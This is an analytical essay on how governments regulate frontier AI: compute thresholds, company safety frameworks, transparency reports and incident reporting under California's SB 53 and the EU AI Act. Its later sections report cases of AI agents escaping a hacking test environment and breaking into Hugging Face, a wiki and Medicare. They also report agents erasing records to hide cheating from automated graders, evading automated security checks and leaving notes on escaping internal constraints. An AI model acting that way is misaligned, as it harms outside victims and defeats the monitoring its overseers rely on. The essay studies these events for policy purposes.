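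General progress in efficiency matters most in the long run. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. If the capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, three years later a developer could reproduce it with 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the American threshold. The threshold would cover the capability at first, when few companies could build such a model and testers were looking for the danger, but would no longer cover it once many more companies could build one.

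Transformer's argument for thresholds is therefore convincing about the first appearance of a danger, but it barely covers the danger's later spread, which the article openly sets aside. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse guide gradually, but reasoning models arrived within months of their paper. Compute still separates the largest developers from nearly everyone else, but it has become less reliable for telling advanced models apart.

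### How many models are above each line?

Epoch AI's list, which runs only to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10²⁵ operations in training and another 22 that might have. The 33 models came from 12 developers, few enough for a regulator to know. They include Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵. By Epoch's estimates, several models had already passed the EU's threshold by July 2024, when Cohere's primer said that probably no existing model met the thresholds.

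Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), have estimates above the American threshold. Epoch marks the Claude Opus 4 figure as speculative and thinks the true total could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's engineers presumably know which side of the threshold the model was on, but nobody can tell from Epoch's range.

The numbers have probably grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch counts a model and its later refinements as one, so a law that treated each refined version as a new model would count more.

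Two hundred models would strain an office that wanted to examine each one carefully. Raising the threshold as the frontier moves would keep the list short but exempt more models trained with less compute. Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower the threshold, while evidence that models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it. A government can't decide whether to raise or lower it from compute alone, because it needs to know what the models near the threshold can do.

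The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports in October 2025, including studies of compute thresholds and of a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Such research requires specialists, even if it produces a single new number that anyone can apply.

### Who checks the total?

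Outsiders could calculate the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the model's parameter count and dataset size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds that developers increasingly withhold these figures and that the most capable systems are the least transparent. Reliable public estimates of training compute are very hard to find for the closed models that led the field in 2026.

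When a developer withholds those details, Epoch AI may infer compute from a model's benchmark results. On models whose true totals it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's line, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Errors of that size are acceptable for studying trends but too large to justify accusing a company of breaking the law. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, since they may follow a different pattern. The method is also somewhat circular, because a regulator who inferred compute from capability might as well regulate capability.

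Regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply the supporting evidence itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking whether such figures are accurate or whether a company has disclosed every relevant training run.

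Cloud companies already keep records of which chips each customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. They don't cover a company that trains in its own data centre, and if a customer splits a job among several providers, no single provider has a record of all of it. An inspector would also need the developer's logs to find out which chip-hours went into the finished model and which went into failed experiments or another project.

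Electricity meters can show that a site is doing a lot of computing, but a climate simulation may look much like AI training. Software can tell the two apart with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide training. A tamper-resistant counter on each chip would be a more direct solution. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use.

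Honest disagreement about models near the threshold may be a bigger problem than outright lying. According to Transformer, a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then deceive the government about its size, with a good chance of getting caught. That seems right for the largest developers, which have a lot to lose and many employees who know the truth. But a company at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations has an incentive to use a low estimate of how fast its chips ran, and an official without access to the logs has no good way to challenge it.

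### Other ways to decide who is covered

A government could choose a different trigger, or several. The alternatives vary a good deal in how much an official would need to know.

| Trigger | What an official would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Ordinary accounts | Misses a well-funded laboratory with little to sell |
| Research spending | Accounts, and a rule for what counts as AI research | Large companies can classify the same work in different ways |
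| Number of users | A count from the provider and a rule against double counting | Known only after release, and close to zero for an internal model |
| Measured capability | Good tests and specialists to run and interpret them | Expensive, and of little use before training |
| Training compute | The developer's total, and some means of checking it | Misses efficient models and computing at the time of use |

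Regulators need the least expertise to apply a revenue test, and the state laws already use one to decide which frontier developers must write a safety framework. But revenue tracks commercial success more closely than danger. A company with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could train a very capable model, yet it wouldn't have to publish a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

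Thresholds based on user numbers suit harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as biased answers or bad medical advice. The EU's Digital Services Act sets one for online platforms at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. User thresholds work badly for internal models, such as the main one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing compute thresholds with user numbers to catch the most widely used models, and with capability tests to catch the most capable.

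Legislators would like to measure capability, but measuring it takes the most expertise. Somebody has to choose the tests, try hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and decide which score is alarming. The Commission says it may in future take benchmarks into account when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. An official could easily apply a published benchmark, but developers could tune their models to it, and more capable models may detect that they are being tested.

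Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate companies instead of models, based on some feature of the whole business, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. This would avoid several problems with counting compute, such as deciding whether an updated model is a new one or which training rounds belong to it. A company that spends billions on research would be covered even if its best model was small and efficient. The law could also deal with matters that aren't specific to one model, such as security, internal use and how the company handles warnings from its staff.

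The state laws use revenue as well as compute, but they cover a company only if it trains a large enough model. A legislature could add a threshold for research spending and cover any company that crosses either that or the compute threshold. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047 combined compute, cost and similar capability in much this way, and calls the result "a bit of a fudge". An official would need an accountant to apply the spending test, and an accountant is easier to find than a machine-learning team.

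Spending is a poor way to identify a small company that copies a dangerous capability cheaply or modifies someone else's published model. Such a company might fall below every threshold in the table except measured capability, and nobody would have a reason to test its model for that. Lowering the other thresholds enough to catch it would also catch many harmless businesses. Heim and Koessler would not apply compute thresholds to tort or criminal law, so a small developer whose model hurts someone could still end up in court.

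## Can a government use the reports it receives?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports. A large developer's report must include basic facts about the new model, the results of risk assessments, whether outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took under its safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). There is no official form. A company can use the system card, a technical document that companies already publish with each new model, as long as it contains the required information.

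A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, and New York will collect similar reports from 2027.

In the EU, most of the detail goes to the AI Office instead of the public. Before the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

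### Complete reports and sound tests

An official with no technical training can compare a company's conduct with its framework and check whether a report came out on time and includes every required part. Judging the tests behind the report, and whether they support its conclusion, requires a specialist.

Checking reports for missing sections is useful because a government can prove that a section is missing without an expert witness. But a complete report can describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present AI test results, scores how completely developers report them. It warns that a test can score well even when important information exists only in internal records of the test run. It also warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as evidence that its testing was good.

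Even an accurate test result can mislead if customers run the model with different software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how models' safety scores changed with the software around them. In a set-up called map-reduce, the software splits a job into pieces, gives each piece to the model separately and combines the answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the share of safe answers was between 1 and 38 percentage points lower under map-reduce, depending on the model. If a company reported a score of 90% without map-reduce, a customer using map-reduce might get anything from 52% to 89%.

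The paper proposes that system cards include a grid with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each set-up. An official could easily spot an empty cell, but somebody who knows how customers use the model would still have to judge whether the columns were the right ones.

### What one system card lets an outsider check

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can use tools to work through long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) uses the company's own capability ratings, in which "High" triggers extra safeguards. The table lists four of the company's claims about the model.

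| OpenAI's claim | What a non-specialist can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats the model as High in biology and applies the safeguards it uses for other GPT-5 models | Which safeguards OpenAI describes, and whether it described the same ones before | That they would stop a determined user |
| The model doesn't reach High in AI self-improvement | That OpenAI gave a rating | The rating |
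| Users can choose, for each project, which websites the model may visit while it runs | The setting itself, by opening the product | That the model can't get round it |
| The model didn't show long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods | That OpenAI says it has no definitive test for this | That the substitute tests measure the right thing |

The claim about autonomy soon became central to a legal dispute (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

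OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted it hadn't followed it.

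Checking whether a company followed its own framework is supposed to be the part of the law that ordinary officials can manage. If the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework correctly, they can do this knowing only that OpenAI rated the model High and that the safeguards were absent. If OpenAI read it correctly, officials must also decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its own judgment of autonomy on substitute tests and the opinion of its experts, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

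A court could settle what the sentence in the framework means, as it would with a contract. But if it accepted OpenAI's reading, the Attorney General would have to prove something the company says it can't yet measure properly. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Six months later, at the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan still couldn't say whether anyone was complying with the act.

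Secrecy is normal in an investigation, but here it leaves other developers, who are writing their own frameworks, without official guidance on whether a company may explain an ambiguous promise in the same document that announces the product. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

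### When a company rewrites its promises

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term. The EU's code of practice asks companies to send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. An official who wants to know whether a company has weakened its promises would naturally start with these explanations.

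Developers' reports leave out a great deal. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions. He traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions to see whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed.

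Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to such things as a commitment's scope, its trigger or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu sorted them into three groups:

- In 140 cases, the company's account told the reader what had changed and in which direction.
- In 134 cases, it mentioned the commitment or the general kind of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change.
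- In 118 cases, it gave no sign of the change.

On a lenient reading, Zhu counts only the last group as silent, for a rate of 118/392, or 30%. On a strict reading he also counts the middle group, for a rate of (118 + 134)/392, or 64%. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict reading, companies did not identify 70% of these changes and 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who write a changelog may be more eager to describe what they have added.

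A non-specialist could have used some of the lost details. Google DeepMind's framework had set a danger level for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version kept the phrase "substantially accelerating" but dropped the doubling and the dates, while the announcement said that DeepMind had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. The next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the changelog's 12 items mentioned the change.

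These numbers are somewhat uncertain. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. No other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the two rates to 49% and 20%.

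SB 53's duty to justify revisions doesn't seem to have helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu suggests making companies list each material change and its direction. A redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion, would provide most of this information. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

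An agency doesn't need a new law to detect changes in a company's framework, because ordinary software can compare the current version with an older one if the agency has kept a copy. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with changed text under the same label or at the same web address, and two of the changes were material. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers could not check its changelog. Saving a dated copy of every framework is clerical work, and it would probably help enforcement more than many technical hires would. The agency would still need someone who understands the purpose of the original promise to judge whether a change matters.

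### Did the laws make companies more open?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of Stanford's yearly study, is the widest survey of disclosure. It appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a starting point but can't show the effects of the American laws. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

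Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford HAI cautions that this was the first edition to revise the original indicators. The index also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The fall in the average therefore doesn't show how much less the same companies disclosed about the same things.

The index also partly reflects which companies cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably better than the rest, which suggests that customers can sometimes get information that the public can't.

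In Europe, signing the voluntary code of practice seems to have made little difference to how much companies disclose publicly. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of AI models for the German public sector, rated the openness of 39 models. The 18 from companies that had signed the code averaged 27.6, and the others averaged 26.3. Signatories disclosed more about how people may use their models but less about computing and energy. On those two topics, they published 5.6% of the information the researchers looked for, compared with 16.7% for non-signatories. The comparison is a little unfair to signatories, because more of the other models were probably open-weight releases, which reveal some details automatically. Signatories may also have told the AI Office things that they didn't publish.

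The EU's requirement that developers summarise their training content had a slow start too. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had described their data only in broad terms, without naming sources. Hugging Face had published detailed templates, which shows more detail was possible. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the rule.

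None of these studies establishes whether what companies publish is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard way to audit them exists.

### The power to ask for more

An official who finds a report too thin can ask the company questions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information and documents (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It began by writing to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission didn't name the companies. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*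 (Nemko Digital, 2026).

Such a request comes before any formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon on November 9 that the August letters asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. All the companies had replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers, Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. If the office still had 40 people working on safety, it had barely more than one per company.

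Three days before Virkkunen spoke, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and how the companies had responded. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen's explanation for the second round of questions is the most useful evidence so far on what reports can do. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Relations had looked better in July, when The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue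 AI agent hacks* reported Commission officials as saying that both companies had told them about the first incidents before making them public.

The companies may also dispute the scope of the questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Providers' duties apply to models they place on the EU market, but OpenAI was using the main model in the Hugging Face break-in only internally.

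American officials have asked questions based on less formal information. On August 4, 2026, a group of State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and other laws, "based on facts already in the public record". They cited accounts of an agent that had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and of tests in which the monitoring systems had been disconnected. Lawyers can write such a letter without a machine-learning team, but they need journalists or insiders to uncover the facts first.

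### Does asking good questions take expertise?

Interpreting a company's incident count is harder than asking for it. If a company reports three incidents, an experienced investigator would ask what share of its test runs had been searched for unauthorised activity. If the share was a tenth, and those runs were typical, the true number is probably closer to 30. The Commission's question about models that are harder to monitor is similar, and somebody had to follow the technical debate to think of it.

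Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office needs to ask developers about their decisions as well as their results. A developer has to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. These choices affect how safe the model is, but no rule makes companies disclose them as choices. She proposes a standard public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

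Specialists could turn such a taxonomy into a questionnaire for ordinary officials to send out whenever a new model comes out. If one company stopped testing after two weeks and another after two months, the officials could ask the first company why. This would let a small amount of expertise cover many reports. It would work less well on a new kind of danger, because the specialists wouldn't have known to ask about it.

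A questionnaire would especially suit the quarterly reports on internal use, because the public can't help officials read them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check its reports. But the paper considers the incentive to mislead weak, because officials could use the written record against the company if its claims turned out to be false.

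That argument is persuasive about deliberate lies by a company that expects the truth to come out. It is less persuasive about the problem Virkkunen described, because a company that doesn't know what its agents are doing can file a false report in good faith. To detect such an error, an official would need the company's logs or an outside investigator with access to them.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

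Governments have made disclosure work in a technical field before. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, large factories have had to report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the program itself doesn't limit the releases.

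The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day in 1989 when the EPA first released the data. Reported releases of the original group of chemicals fell by roughly 45% between 1988 and 1999. Disclosure can't explain the whole decline, since Congress also tightened air-pollution law in 1990 and some factories changed how they calculated their releases.

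The inventory also relied on companies' own figures, which weren't always right. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared them with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings didn't always match the large reductions companies had reported. They could make this comparison because the government had its own instruments outside the factories.

Reporting chemicals in pounds let a newspaper rank the factories in a county and a manager compare this year with last, even though a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. AI developers have no common unit of this kind. OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's ASL-3 are defined differently, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. Even results from the same test may not be comparable if the companies ran it with different software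 around the model.

Governments could still borrow part of the method by choosing a few things that companies can count consistently, such as the number of times an agent got into an outside system without permission. They would also have to collect figures on how much monitoring each company did. Otherwise, a company that searched all its test runs could look worse than one that searched a tenth of them, even if its agents behaved better.

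## Do incident reports cover new kinds of failure?

Incident reporting should be the best tool for catching new kinds of failure, because a developer can report something that no official thought to ask about. But the developer must notice the event, recognise that it meets the legal definition of an incident, report it in time and reach an official who can act. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, only about 41% of incidents would get through all four.

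Each step in reporting an incident takes technical knowledge. Engineers have to distinguish a misbehaving model from normal activity on a research network, and someone then has to decide whether what they found meets a legal definition. California's deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so it matters when its staff understood what they had found. The official who receives the notice must work out who else is in danger. Only this last step is the government's job, so an agency with excellent staff may still never learn of an incident if the company fails at an earlier step.

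### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used to share information, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

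| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal system and take it offline; hacking tests resume on July 7 |
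| July 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion earlier that week, announces it without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives a further alert about its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, concludes that they were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
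| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's engineers noticed strange behaviour three times before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the problem because they didn't understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. As late as July 17, it was asking about the break-in as a possible victim.

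Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. It told law enforcement but didn't know whose agents were responsible. A law that requires only developers to report misses what the victim knows. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its emergency office is required to read only the reports that developers send.

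The reporting deadline also depends on what counts as discovering an incident. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, a 15-day deadline would have run until August 4. If it discovered the incident when its team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, the deadline would have passed around June 10, a month before the attack. A company that is slow to understand its own alerts therefore gets more time to report.

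Staff who do understand an alert may be unsure whether the law protects them. In the act as passed, the special whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the research network running might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the act, but this is little help if the act didn't require the event to be reported.

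### Applying California's definition

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. The California Legislature's wording appears here beside the facts of the Hugging Face case.

| Wording of SB 53 | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury" | No. The agents took credentials, data and code, and nobody has reported an injury |
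| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but it would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but without any reported injury |
| A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", if this happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Possibly. This category doesn't require an injury, but every part of it is open to dispute |

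At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Press coverage offers two explanations: nobody suffered the required harm, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation.

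The harm requirement rules out the first three categories. The evaluation exclusion applies only to the fourth, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. A company could reply that a test of hacking with the safeguards off naturally invites a model to get around controls. Both readings are arguable, and no court has chosen between them.

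Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is also a technical question. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Since companies rely on automated systems for much of their monitoring, fooling those systems should probably count as deceiving the company.

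The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's technical report describes the event as the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and the damage was limited. An emergency-management official can easily establish that nobody died, but needs a specialist to decide whether this part of the definition was met. Whether the event fell into the fourth category was therefore less clear than the office's answer suggests.

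Legislators deliberately limited certain categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this limit among the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. The change gave up early warning of failures in those categories that hurt nobody, and the case for requiring disclosure first depends on that warning.

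A report might not have achieved much anyway. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but that list omits other companies that might be in danger. The act also doesn't authorise the office to stop a test or demand a company's logs. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may struggle to describe a new kind of failure usefully without revealing which company was involved.

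### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because it had several triggers. In July he had told KQED that SB 53 was a strong law, though he didn't regard the work as finished.

The text of SB 1047 mostly supports him. As the legislature passed it, the bill gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about an AI safety incident, defined as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm". That could happen in any of four ways:

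- a covered model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested;
- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to its weights, or the weights escape;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

The first and third describe the Hugging Face case well. Neither required anyone to be hurt, and the definition had no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could still have argued about how much the incident increased the risk of critical harm, which generally meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also applied only to models above both a compute and a cost threshold, and outsiders don't know whether the internal research model that did much of the work would have qualified.

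So Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report. But the bill wouldn't have helped OpenAI's staff understand their alerts any sooner. If they had still reached their conclusion on July 20, the state could have heard as late as July 23, two days after everyone else. The bill's reporting rule would have helped more with incidents that a company recognises and keeps to itself.

### What Europe counts as serious

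OpenAI did notify EU officials, as *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI, mentions. It is less clear that the law required OpenAI to do so.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
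- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is wider than California's list, since it includes lesser harm to property and has no $1 billion minimum. But harm still has to occur, so a break-in that a company stops before it causes serious loss may not qualify.

Article 55 of the Act is binding and requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models explain which models and companies it considers covered, but they don't bind the courts. The code of practice is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign it can show another way that it complies with the Act.

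The code adds deadlines for a first report. A signatory has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category fits the Hugging Face case better than anything in the Act's list. OpenAI signed the code, so it had promised more than the Act clearly required.

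The Act's duty may still not have applied to the internal research model, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU, a regulator could argue that its role was enough to trigger the duty. Lawyers can argue about what counts as placing a model on the market, but they need the developer's logs to work out which model did what.

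OpenAI's notification therefore shows that a company under scrutiny will sometimes report an incident even when it is unclear whether the rules require it to, but a company with less to lose might read the same rules and decide not to report.

### The wiki and Medicare

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to tell the public, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

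That explanation may well have been sincere, since the wiki was dormant and there was no obvious victim. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories either. But the agents had been writing to a website that didn't belong to OpenAI, and knowing that before July would have been a useful warning. The engineers detected the event and understood roughly what had happened, but reporting failed because no one had written a category that covered it.

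The Australian Medicare case shows how reporting is delayed when a company takes longer to discover an incident. OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on September 10, at least 72 days after the access. If it made the discovery after the first week of August, more than half of that time passed before it knew there was anything to report.

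No reporting deadline could have shortened the first part of that delay. For the second part, a 15-day deadline would have allowed a notice on September 10 only if OpenAI made its discovery on August 26 or later. A 72-hour deadline would have required an earlier notice for any discovery in August. Changing deadlines, as some have proposed, would therefore help only after a company understands an event. To shorten the first part, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents and search old logs, and somebody would have to judge whether the search was good enough.

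The public record of these failures is still growing. California counts more than 80 incidents in its lawsuit over the break-ins. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

### How many reports can an office read?

The obvious remedy is to make near misses reportable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real harm or could have, though it notes that experts hadn't agreed on a definition by July 2025. The second part of the definition would cover the break-in and the warnings before it, but it has no clear limit, because almost any mistake by an agent with internet access could have caused harm in some circumstances.

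Suppose ten developers each run a million agent tests a year, and agents do something unauthorised in one test out of 1,000. If companies had to report every case, officials would receive 10,000 reports a year, or about 40 each working day. Reading them at half an hour each would take up most of three people's time. Suppose also that 20 of the 10,000 reports matter, and that a reader without much training spots 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The office would send its experts 517 reports, of which 18 would matter.

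If the same office used California's harm requirement, it might receive no reports in most years and never learn about any of the 20. A single severity threshold somewhere in between would again require technical judgment, because somebody would have to estimate how bad a near miss might have been.

An office without specialists could sort events by facts that anyone can check. The most useful fact is probably whether a company's agent used or changed someone else's system without permission. The Hugging Face, wiki and Medicare cases would all count, whatever damage they did. Companies could report such events quickly and send a periodic summary of the rest.

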